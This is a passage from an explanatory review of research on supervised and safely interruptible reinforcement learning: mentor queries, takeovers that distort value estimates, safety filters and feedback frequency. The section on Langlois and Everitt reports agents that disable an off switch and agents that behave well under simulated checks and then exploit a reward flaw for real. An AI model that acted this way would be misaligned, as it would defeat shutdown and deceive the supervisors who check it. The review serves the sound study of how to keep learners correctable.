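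This worst case is unusual because the mentor's policy must contain more and more unrelated switches as the deployment gets longer, and few human overseers follow a rule like that. The theorem still rules out any query schedule that is both sparse and safe everywhere, so any argument that rare supervision is enough must include a claim about how simple the right behaviour is.

### When rare questions are enough

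The simplest positive case has a single number as its input, such as the distance to an obstacle, and a mentor whose policy changes action only a few times along that line. Let K be the number of stretches on which the mentor's action stays the same. "Brake if the obstacle is closer than 20 metres" has K = 2. One of the paper's algorithms divides the line into buckets of length 1/g and works as follows:

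1. If the current bucket contains no earlier answer, query the mentor.
2. If it does, copy that answer.
3. Once a bucket has seen T/g steps, split it in half. A half without an answer needs a new query.

If the inputs span a distance D, the algorithm makes at most (D + 4)g queries, and its regret is at most 2LKT/g². These bounds include all constants, so we can calculate a limit on regret for a given query rate. The table assumes a million steps, with L = 1, K = 2 and D = 1.

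| g | Most queries, as a share of steps | Most added risk of catastrophe over the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 100% (no guarantee) |
| 20,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 40,000 | 20% | 0.25% |

Doubling the bound on queries cuts the bound on risk to a quarter. Both columns are upper bounds, so the actual risks may be much lower.

For inputs with n numbers, the main positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and could learn if catastrophes were impossible. In one version, an adversary can choose any inputs, but the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. In the other, the inputs must be *smooth*, meaning that they cannot concentrate too heavily in any small region, but the class needs only a finite *VC dimension*, the largest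 number of inputs on which it contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. Braking rules with a single cut-off distance have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one.

The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and then, at each step:

1. With a fixed probability p, it queries the mentor at random and lowers the weight of candidates that would have acted differently.
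2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate according to the weights and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
3. It finds the nearest input on record at which the mentor took *that same action*. If this is farther away than a set threshold, it queries the mentor and records the answer.
4. If the input is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

Matching on the action is important because a mentor who has always braked at a certain junction gives the agent plenty of evidence about braking there but none about accelerating. Selective sampling, by comparison, does not account for how much harm a wrong choice might do.

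The random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance threshold limits how much risk each mistake adds. With n = 1 and a million steps, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each adds at most 0.0001 × L of risk, so the total is at most about 0.01 × L. The agent queries on about 10% of steps.

The query rate is lower in longer deployments, but within a deployment the agent checks with the mentor at random with the same probability p from the first day to the last. Only the queries about unfamiliar inputs taper off as the record fills up.

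### Reward as well as survival

An agent may survive without doing anything useful, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to earning reward where some actions have permanent effects. They compare the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a bad state that the mentor would have avoided, its total reward falls further behind the mentor's at every later step.

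They prove that an algorithm with a strong enough catastrophe guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The algorithm's total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times its bound on catastrophe, so if the bound tends to zero, the average loss per step does too. The catastrophe guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so the researchers can choose one that tracks where the agent is likely to end up. With that choice, the guarantee keeps the agent's states close to the mentor's.

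The number of queries the method needs rises steeply with the number of dimensions, n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 query rate is T^(−1/(4n+2)) and the 2025 rate is T^(−1/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions and a million steps, these rates are 72% and 53%. Reducing the 2025 rate to 10% would take 10²² steps, or about 16 trillion years for a robot that receives 20 commands a second. The researchers call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space of situations with queries. For now the theorems establish that safe learning with a falling query rate is possible, but they don't show how often a robot with cameras should ask for help.

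### Who supplies the measure of similarity

The agent needs only the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant one on record, not the value of L or an explicit numerical description of its situation. Somebody must still build the tool that computes this distance, and the theorems assume that the tool is always right.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so an answer about one should apply to the other. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would rate two very different cases as nearly identical. A good measure has to place them far apart, so its designer must already know something about where the dangers are.

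*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents can recognise unfamiliar situations in the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. In 1,000 test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could ask a second program, trained on such levels, for its next action. Asking for help improved the score under every rule tested for when to ask. But when the rules relied on the agent's uncertainty about its next action, most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better than these uncertainty-based rules, and about as well as an anomaly detector.

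The likely reason is that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. To check this, the researchers trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The one that saw the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The experiment covers only one game and one training method, and missing a coin is not catastrophic. But it shows how the similarity assumption can fail, because two situations can look alike to an agent whose training never required it to tell them apart. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for this problem, in which agents train without an expert and must then decide when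 to hand over control in changed environments.

### Asking when plausible worlds disagree

The Bayesian alternative does not use a distance measure. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each possible world on a list and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It then takes the most probable worlds until their probabilities add up to at least β, say 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case reward among them.

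Such an agent avoids anything new, so it also needs a mentor. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one possible world and one possible mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor to take over if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the sampled mentor would earn 0.9, the agent's worst case is 0.6, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent then asks with probability 0.3/2, or 15%. As the gap between the two rewards closes, the probability of asking tends to zero, and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

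The main safety theorem covers events that have never happened, and it doesn't require the designers to name the disasters they fear. For every such event that is simple enough to compute, the list contains a world model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No observation can rule out this model before the event happens. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the model, so causing the event has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent does something else or asks.

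The required level of pessimism, β, can be extremely high. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/(c · w), where w is the initial probability of the real world and c is the twin's probability relative to it. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β must be 99.99999% to bring this bound down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter also give no limit on how many queries the agent makes before the query rate falls, and computing the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple lists of worlds.

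Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply a similar idea to an agent that only copies a demonstrator. The agent gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives left and right probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives 50% each, the agent goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30% of the time, and asks 20% of the time. In a toy simulation of a travel agency whose clients leave after bad restaurant recommendations, the agent asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in 20 runs. Most steps required no recommendation, and the query rate among those that did was about 4%. The paper's theorem is far looser than this result, because its limit on the sum of the cubed query probabilities is above 10⁵⁰ for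 these settings, while the sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the agent asked at every step.

Kosoy obtains tighter limits by allowing only a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. The agent acts without asking only if the advisor might have taken the same action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out. The number of queries grows roughly with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer needs about ten times as many queries. However, with finitely many states, an agent could eventually ask about every one of them, which is impossible when the same situation never occurs twice.

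### Mentors who make mistakes

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's guarantee doesn't require an optimal mentor, but it is only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one. An agent that matches this mentor meets the guarantee but will probably still cause a catastrophe over those steps. The researchers suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no nearly perfect mentor exists for it.

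Their mentor must also be deterministic, like the expert in the main bounds for STAGGER. A tired overseer who brakes at a junction in the morning but forgets to in the evening violates this assumption, and the agent may then fail to brake at similar junctions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do allow a demonstrator who acts partly at random. Events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts, but the protection is weak because the upper limit on the imitator's risk falls much more slowly than the demonstrator's risk.

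Kosoy allows the advisor to perform poorly, as long as they never enter a trap and always have some small chance of taking the best action. The agent can then learn to outperform them. This seems a more realistic demand on a human overseer, since many people can reliably avoid disaster in a job without doing it especially well. Never entering a trap is still a lot to ask of someone who is tired.

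### When the world changes after queries have become rare

The theorems that use a distance measure cover some kinds of change. If a delivery robot moves to a new district, its inputs are far from anything on record, so it starts asking for help again. A low query rate can therefore rise again, and supervisors have to stay available.

Changes that the agent's inputs don't reveal are more dangerous. Suppose a warehouse gets a new floor coating that looks the same to a robot's cameras but is more slippery. The mentor knows this and would now slow down at corners. The robot finds a close match in its records and takes the corner at the old speed. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that the mentor's policy is fixed and that old answers remain nearly as safe as new ones.

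At a query rate of 10%, random queries would still reveal the change within about ten steps on average. But the weights on the candidate policies reflect every earlier check, so after 50,000 answers that favoured the old speed, a few contrary answers would barely change them. One fix is to discard old answers as they age and keep a permanent minimum query rate. This means giving up the goal of a query rate that tends to zero, which I think is right wherever hidden changes are likely.

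Cohen and Hutter allow the world to change in any way, as long as their agent's list of possible worlds includes one that changes in the same way. For the warehouse, the list must include a world in which the floor becomes slippery on that date. A very broad list contains such worlds, but nobody can compute the agent's beliefs over a list that broad.

### With nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) reduce the query rate to zero. Their agent has no mentor and can only carry out an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for acting changes only gradually with distance from a familiar situation where acting is known to earn a positive reward.

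They prove that an agent which always acts on its first step, however strange the input, can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. Its average regret tends to zero when the inputs all come from one fixed distribution, although the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

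Abstaining cannot replace a mentor when every input is unfamiliar. If every input lies at distance T from the familiar one, acting even once can lose about L × T, while never acting can forgo a reward of T, so no algorithm can guarantee that average regret tends to zero. Abstaining keeps the agent safe but teaches it nothing, whereas a mentor's answer would both keep it safe and teach it.

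## How takeovers distort what a reinforcement learner learns

The agents in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's theorems learn only from the actions their mentor chooses. A reinforcement learner also learns from the reward that follows, and after a takeover the human's actions produce part of that reward. If the learner credits all of it to its own earlier choices, it can learn to prefer situations it can't handle alone.

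### A rescue that makes a bad choice look good

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by a ramp or by a flight of steps. On the ramp it succeeds 80% of the time without help. On the steps it succeeds only 10% of the time alone, but a human who takes over there always gets it to the door. If the human takes over with probability p whenever the robot is on the steps, the success rate the robot observes there is

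(1 − p) × 0.1 + p × 1 = 0.1 + 0.9p.

The apparent value of the steps exceeds the ramp's 0.8 once p is above 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. At p = 0.5 it is 0.55 instead of 0.1, a large error, but the robot still prefers the ramp. At p = 0.9 it is 0.91, so the robot switches to the steps. Its success rate under supervision then rises from 80% to 91%, while its unaided success rate falls from 80% to 10%.

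At p = 1, the robot never sees what its own actions do on the steps, and more training under the same rule won't change that. Intervening less often corrects the error, but slowly. Suppose the human rescues the robot on its first 900 attempts at the steps and then stops. A learner that averages over all its records needs another 258 attempts, about 232 of them failures, before it rates the steps below the ramp.

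### Which updates absorb the rescue

Most reinforcement learners don't simply average the outcomes of whole attempts. After each step, they move their estimate for the action just taken toward a target,

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is an action in that state, and Q is the current estimate of its value. The *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

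Algorithms differ in which a′ they use. *Sarsa* uses the action the system took next. It is *on-policy*, meaning it estimates the value of the behaviour that produced the data. *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not anyone took it. It is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy from data that another produced.

The table shows what each method would conclude about the steps with p = 0.9 and no discounting, given enough data.

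| Method | Estimated value of taking the steps |
|---|---|
| Average over whole attempts | 0.91 |
| Sarsa | 0.91 |
| Q-learning, choosing among actions the robot can perform | 0.10 |
| Q-learning, with the human's manoeuvre counted as one of the robot's options | 1.00 |

The last estimate is correct if the robot can copy the manoeuvre and so succeed alone, but badly wrong if the human relies on something the robot lacks, such as a better view. If the software stores the action the robot proposed instead of the one the human took, the rescue looks like a lucky effect of the steps, and Q-learning also gives 0.91.

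### Interruptions the learner should ignore

Interventions can also make a good choice look bad. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it has a reason to stay indoors.

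They call a learner *safely interruptible* if its policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. During an interruption, the learner follows a fixed policy π_INT, such as stopping all motion. In state s it therefore takes action a with probability

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s),

where π is the learner's own policy, I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

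Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, an agent can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step, or alternate between two places for a reward of 1 per step. The operator interrupts only in the second place, and an interrupted step earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Alternating is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if they take effect at least half the time. Sarsa learns the lower value and stays put, so even after the operator stops interrupting, it never collects the experience that would correct its estimate. *Safe Sarsa* fixes this with a small change: it draws the next action in its update, a′, from the learner's own policy, even when an interruption has replaced that action.

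Even a safely interruptible learner needs to explore, so θ must start below 1. One schedule that satisfies the theorem is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n counts visits to the state and c is at most 1. The learner's rate of random exploration must also shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With c = 1, interruptions take effect 90% of the time on the 100th visit and 99% of the time on the 10,000th. The chance that the learner explores without being overruled falls in proportion to 1/n, which is slow enough for it to keep trying every action indefinitely.

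In this schedule, interruptions become more reliable over time, while most practical schedules make interventions rarer. The two are compatible because θ is how often pressing the stop button works, not how often a person presses it. On the 100th visit, one press in ten does nothing, which would be unacceptable in a car. The theorem also doesn't apply to cars, because it assumes that the learner can get from every state to every other and so recover from any mistake.

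### Ignoring the overseer or adapting to it

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether a learner adapts to interventions depends on the objective behind its update, and in particular on which next action the update uses. Researchers had suspected that off-policy learners ignore interventions and on-policy learners adapt to them, but the paper's "Virtual Sarsa" is on-policy and ignores them, as Q-learning does. Its update draws the next action, a′, from the learner's own policy, as Safe Sarsa's does. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that was actually carried out, and it adapts.

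They compared these three algorithms with *evolution strategies*, which try out variants of a whole policy and favour those that earn the most reward. In one test, the agent chose whether to do a job for real or in simulation. Completing the job earned 2 points for real and 0 in simulation, and exploiting a flaw in the reward added 1 point either way. Whenever the agent chose the real job, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted the real job and the agent lost 3 points.

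Two other tests used small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions were random.

| Algorithm | Supervised job | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses the real job, tries to exploit the flaw and is stopped | No | Yes |
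| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in simulation, then exploits the flaw for real | Yes | No |

The policies in the supervised job were the same in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which fools the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable even though they get less reward, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

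The whisky test shows the drawback of ignoring interventions. An algorithm that disregards every change to its actions won't resist an overseer, but it won't avoid damaging itself either. To get both right, designers must decide which changes the learner should treat as interventions and which as part of the world. Recording the action the agent chose, instead of the random one that replaced it, would teach Q-learning to avoid the whisky. But recording proposed actions during human rescues would teach the learner to count on being rescued, which is the opposite of what designers want.

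### Inflated values on real robots

The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the learner keeps a table with a separate entry for each action in each state, and that it tries all of them repeatedly. Robots with cameras estimate values with a neural network, the *critic*, which has to extrapolate to actions that are rare in its training data.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found inflated value estimates in HIL-SERL, whose developers warn against long takeovers that end in success. Its critic, like Virtual Sarsa, uses the learner's own next action in its target, so if its values were stored exactly in a table, they would not include the benefit of the human's rescue. But when a human controls the arm in most of the difficult states, the critic has little data on what the learner's own actions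 do there. It probably extrapolates from the human's successful actions, and the inflated estimate then raises the values of the mistakes that made the takeover necessary.

PACT looks for a drop in predicted progress shortly before a takeover. If the critic rates the robot's action above the human's correction, PACT subtracts the difference from the critic's targets for the steps from that drop to the takeover, with the largest deductions near the takeover. Across five tasks on a real arm, average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the intervention rate fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On the hardest task, assembly, success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. PACT also trains the policy directly to copy the human's corrections, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from correcting the critic's values.

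Learning from whole recorded attempts makes the problem worse, as the table for the steps suggests. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReF-HIL* that a critic trained this way can assign higher values to mistakes when a human later recovers from them. In *ROVE* (2026), such a critic gave noisy values that barely distinguished failures from recoveries when its data contained both. Bonuses for human-corrected states can also spread to the values of earlier states, so *Q-OIL* (2026) keeps the bonuses in a separate critic.

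### Safety filters that stay in place

A *safety filter* is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. To the learner, it resembles an overseer who never gets tired and always steps in at the same point. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter does not limit how good a policy can become, provided the filter stays in place after training. Many researchers have assumed that filters do impose a limit.

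A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest region in which it can be kept safe forever. It makes any policy safe and leaves policies that are already safe unchanged, so the highest reward available behind the filter equals the highest reward of any safe policy. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment also finds the best policy behind the filter. For the delivery robot, this is like having a human who will always be waiting at the steps, which makes taking the steps the right choice.

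The researchers tested approximate filters on a simulated car with two tasks: reaching a goal and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked whether the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either method without a filter. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

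The theorem covers final performance, not learning speed. The stopping filter sped up learning on the circle, probably because unfiltered cars wasted many attempts hitting the wall, but it had less effect on the goal task. A filter that is too cautious can slow exploration. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes filters learned during training that were generally more cautious than a filter with full knowledge of the environment and allowed less free exploration. In some environments, reward also dropped each time the filter was updated and recovered once the policy had adapted. A human overseer might cause a similar setback by changing the intervention rule partway through training.

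### Adding or removing a filter after training

A learner trained with a safety filter can become unsafe when the filter is removed. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles while a filter prevented collisions. They used *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a common algorithm in which one network chooses actions and a critic scores them. When the filter was removed after training, all the robots still reached their goals, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision.

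A filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones hides the differences between the unsafe actions from the learner. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose the highest safe acceleration is 2 and the filter reduces anything above that to 2. Proposals of 3, 5 and 9 then have the same effect and earn the same reward. Even if the best acceleration is 1, the reward doesn't show a learner that proposes 9 that it should go lower. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, the three proposals lose 1, 9 and 49 points, so smaller violations score better.

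Penalizing interventions makes the learner try to avoid them, which is the incentive Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove. Penalties need care when the overseer is a person because, although a learner can't hide from a filter built into its controls, it might be able to avoid a human's attention.

The other reason for the collisions is that the filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contains almost none. Gadipudi and colleagues generated such states by computer, computed the filter's action for each, and trained the policy to copy those actions without having the robots execute them. With this extra training, SAC had no collisions in 300 unfiltered episodes. An alternative that learns only from executed actions also had none, down from 8.0% of episodes without the extra training. With 16 robots in the space instead of three, every episode without the extra training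 had a collision, compared with 2% to 13% of episodes with it.

This resembles DAgger's solution to covariate shift. People who take over early could also label the situations they prevented, but they couldn't answer nearly as many queries as the filter, a program that the researchers queried at every training update.

Adding a filter only after training causes a milder mismatch. In *FAITH* (2026), reward fell when the policy had not trained through the filter, because it had never adapted to the corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy can learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. Theory gives little reassurance about filters added later. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) limits the lost reward to

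√2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the most that one action can gain or lose compared with the policy's average, and δ measures how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 1,400 points. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the bound says nothing useful here.

### Help that must improve on the learner

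A helper can prevent harm, as a filter does, but it can also show the learner something it would take a long time to discover. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) add such a helper to soft actor-critic (SAC) in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*. Their method, GuidedSAC, uses a pair of language models instead of a person. One reviews recent attempts and decides whether to intervene, and the other writes a simple control program. On the continuous-control tasks, GuidedSAC adds the program's output to the learner's action.

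Let g(s) be 1 when the helper intervenes in state s and 0 otherwise. The data then comes from the assisted policy

π̃(a|s) = g(s)·π_help(a|s) + (1 − g(s))·π(a|s),

where π_help is the policy with the helper's correction included. The theory alternates between two steps:

1. *Evaluation* estimates the value of each action, assuming that the assisted policy π̃ acts afterwards.
2. *Improvement* changes the learner's own policy π to favour the actions with the highest estimates.

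Ma and colleagues prove that the learner's policy π converges to the optimal policy if, in every state, the assisted policy has at least as high a value as the learner's current policy alone. The helper therefore doesn't have to be an expert.

This condition becomes harder to meet as the learner improves. A helper that succeeds 60% of the time helps a learner that succeeds 20% of the time but harms one that succeeds 90% of the time. Unless the helper improves too, it has to step in less and less. This is a reason to reduce help over time even if human labour is free.

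But the condition doesn't prevent the rescue problem. The human on the steps always improves on the robot, so the assisted policy is never worse than the robot alone. The evaluation step still values the steps at 0.91 when p = 0.9, because it estimates the value of the *assisted* policy. The proof avoids the problem by assuming that the learner could follow the assisted policy itself. A robot that can copy the rescue will eventually succeed on the steps alone, but the guarantee doesn't apply if the robot can't copy it.

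The algorithm that Ma and colleagues describe for neural networks also differs from the one in their proof. The neural network version estimates value by averaging over the learner's own next actions, as Virtual Sarsa does, instead of the assisted ones. This may make its estimates less likely to include the effect of rescues, but the convergence theorem doesn't strictly apply to the system they tested.

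### When to help, and for how long

Ma and colleagues tested the timing of help on MountainCar, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Plain SAC never discovers the rocking motion. It learns to stand still, because using the engine reduces its reward. In the main experiment, help between steps 50,000 and 53,000 was enough for the learner to start rocking and keep doing so afterwards. SAC with an added reward for novelty needed more than 80,000 steps to find a solution.

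To test timing, Ma and colleagues scheduled a single block of help by hand instead of letting the helper decide when to step in. They started it at step 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000, and separately varied its length between 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Earlier starts worked better, and a moderate length worked best. They suggest that the data from a very short block is diluted by the learner's other records, while a very long block keeps a competent learner from exploring better options.

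MountainCar is an unusually favourable case for early help. Its state is just position and velocity, and success depends on a single trick that a short program can demonstrate from the start and the learner can use as soon as it has seen it. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 17 joints, guidance did little good early in training because the body could not yet balance, and reward rose more slowly than with plain SAC. The large gain came with help given between steps 700,000 and 800,000, once the body had basic stability. The best starting time therefore seems to depend on whether the learner can already use what the helper shows it, and a step count from MountainCar can't be carried over to another task.

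The test also used one continuous block of help per run, so it doesn't show whether 3,000 steps of help would work better as one long takeover or many short ones. A mistimed intervention only wasted training time, since the car could always start again at the bottom of the hill.

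## Simulations that vary only the frequency of feedback

Ma and colleagues' tests of GuidedSAC varied when a single block of help began and how long it lasted. Other researchers have kept the kind of help constant and changed only how often the learner gets it, and for years their results seemed to contradict each other. They mostly use simulations with a scripted teacher, because a human teacher's standards drift over a long experiment.

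### The earlier disagreement

Stahlhut, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues argued for frequent feedback in *Interaction in reinforcement learning reduces the need for finely tuned hyperparameters* (2016). They trained simulated arms with one, two or three joints to reach targets. After each move, the arm had a fixed probability of consulting a scripted teacher. If it did, and the move had taken the hand farther from the target, the arm undid the move and tried another. This works like a veto applied just after the action.

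Feedback didn't speed up learning for the arm with one joint. With two joints, checking 10% of moves helped, and most of the gain came by 30%. The three-joint arm needed more frequent feedback. But Stahlhut and colleagues measured these effects using the *hyperparameters* (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for which feedback had made the largest difference. With the best hyperparameters they tried, arms learned about equally well with and without feedback. Their result is therefore good evidence that frequent feedback can make up for poorly chosen hyperparameters, but weaker evidence that it speeds up learning when they are chosen well.

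Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this claim with several others. They attribute the claim that feedback helps most early in training to *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2016), a study of a simulated robot that cleans a table. They report that *A Robust Approach for Continuous Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Millán-Arias, Fernandes and colleagues, 2020) favoured intermediate frequencies because too much feedback delayed the start of learning, although the agents with the most feedback eventually caught up. Other researchers had argued that very frequent feedback brings gains too small to justify it. These studies used different tasks and measures, and most reported no effect sizes, so their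 published results could not settle the question.

### Five arms and eleven frequencies

Harnack and colleagues kept the undo rule and the scripted teacher, and simulated the arms of two real robots. They used two or four joints of the small humanoid NAO, and two, four or seven joints of a KUKA industrial arm. An arm earned one point for reaching the target zone and nothing otherwise.

The feedback probability, the chance that the teacher checks a given move, took eleven values from 0 to 0.99 and stayed fixed throughout training. Twenty agents per arm trained at each value, or 1,100 in all. The agents were then tested with no teacher and no undoing, so the reported *failure rate*, the share of targets an agent misses, is one minus its unaided success rate.

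The feedback probability is not an intervention rate, because the teacher undoes only the moves that turn out to be bad. It still has a large effect on what the learner experiences. If a share q of the arm's proposed moves are bad and the teacher checks each with probability L, the share of bad moves among those that stand is

q(1 − L) / (1 − qL).

If half of an untrained arm's moves are bad, then 44% of the moves that stand are bad at L = 0.2, 33% at L = 0.5, 9% at L = 0.9 and 1% at L = 0.99. In Stahlhut and colleagues' version of the algorithm, the learner updates only after a move that stands, so it never learns directly from the others. An agent that gets very frequent feedback has little practice recovering from its own wrong moves, which it has to do in the test. Safety filters cause a similar problem when engineers remove them after training.

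### More feedback helped some arms and held back others

To compare learning speeds, Harnack and colleagues noted when the fastest group of agents on each arm first reached a given failure rate, such as 10%, and compared every group's best result up to that moment. They also compared the best results over all of training. The table shows the change in failure rate, in percentage points, relative to agents with no feedback. Negative numbers mean fewer failures, and a dash means no statistically significant difference.

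| Arm | Point of comparison | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | Fastest group at 10% | −18.5 | −21.4 | −20.0 | −19.9 |
| | Best over training | – | −4.0 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| NAO, 4 joints | Fastest group at 50% | – | −33.8 | −41.8 | −49.8 |
| | Best over training | – | – | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | Fastest group at 50% | – | – | +9.1 | +11.2 |
| | Best over training | −4.9 | −4.3 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
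| KUKA, 4 joints | Fastest group at 50% | −19.7 | −25.8 | – | +22.7 |
| | Best over training | – | – | – | +2.1 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | Fastest group at 10% | −3.3 | – | +74.0 | +80.7 |
| | Best over training | −4.4 | −6.9 | −4.0 | −1.8 |

The differences are largest on the 7-joint KUKA arm, where too much feedback delayed learning but did not prevent it. When the fastest group was missing 10% of targets, agents with a feedback probability of 0.9 were still missing almost nine in ten, 74 points worse than agents with no feedback. Agents with a probability of 0.2 did 3.3 points better than those with no feedback. Over the whole of training, though, the best result at 0.9 was 4 points better than the best without feedback, and the best at 0.5 was 6.9 points better.

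The 2-joint NAO did best with frequent feedback, and agents with a feedback probability of 0.7 or more eventually stopped missing targets. But they beat agents at 0.5 by only about 0.2 points, which supports the view that the highest frequencies may not be worth the extra feedback. On the 4-joint NAO, a probability of 0.99 cut failures by almost 50 points early in training, but its best result was 3.2 points worse than without feedback.

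Each earlier claim therefore holds on some of the arms. Early feedback helped on every arm except the 2-joint KUKA, intermediate frequencies worked best for much of training on two arms, and very frequent feedback delayed learning on all three versions of the KUKA. Harnack and colleagues attribute the differences to task complexity. The number of joints can't be the whole explanation, since the two 2-joint arms responded to early feedback in opposite ways. The KUKA tasks also allowed up to 60 steps, compared with 20 or 40 for the NAO, and the target sizes and hyperparameters differed. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

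The small differences deserve less weight than the large ones. The full results include 280 comparisons between feedback and no feedback. If feedback had no effect, about 14 of them would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. The 74-point loss and the 6.9-point gain on the 7-joint KUKA also pass a much stricter test, but the 3.3-point gain does not.

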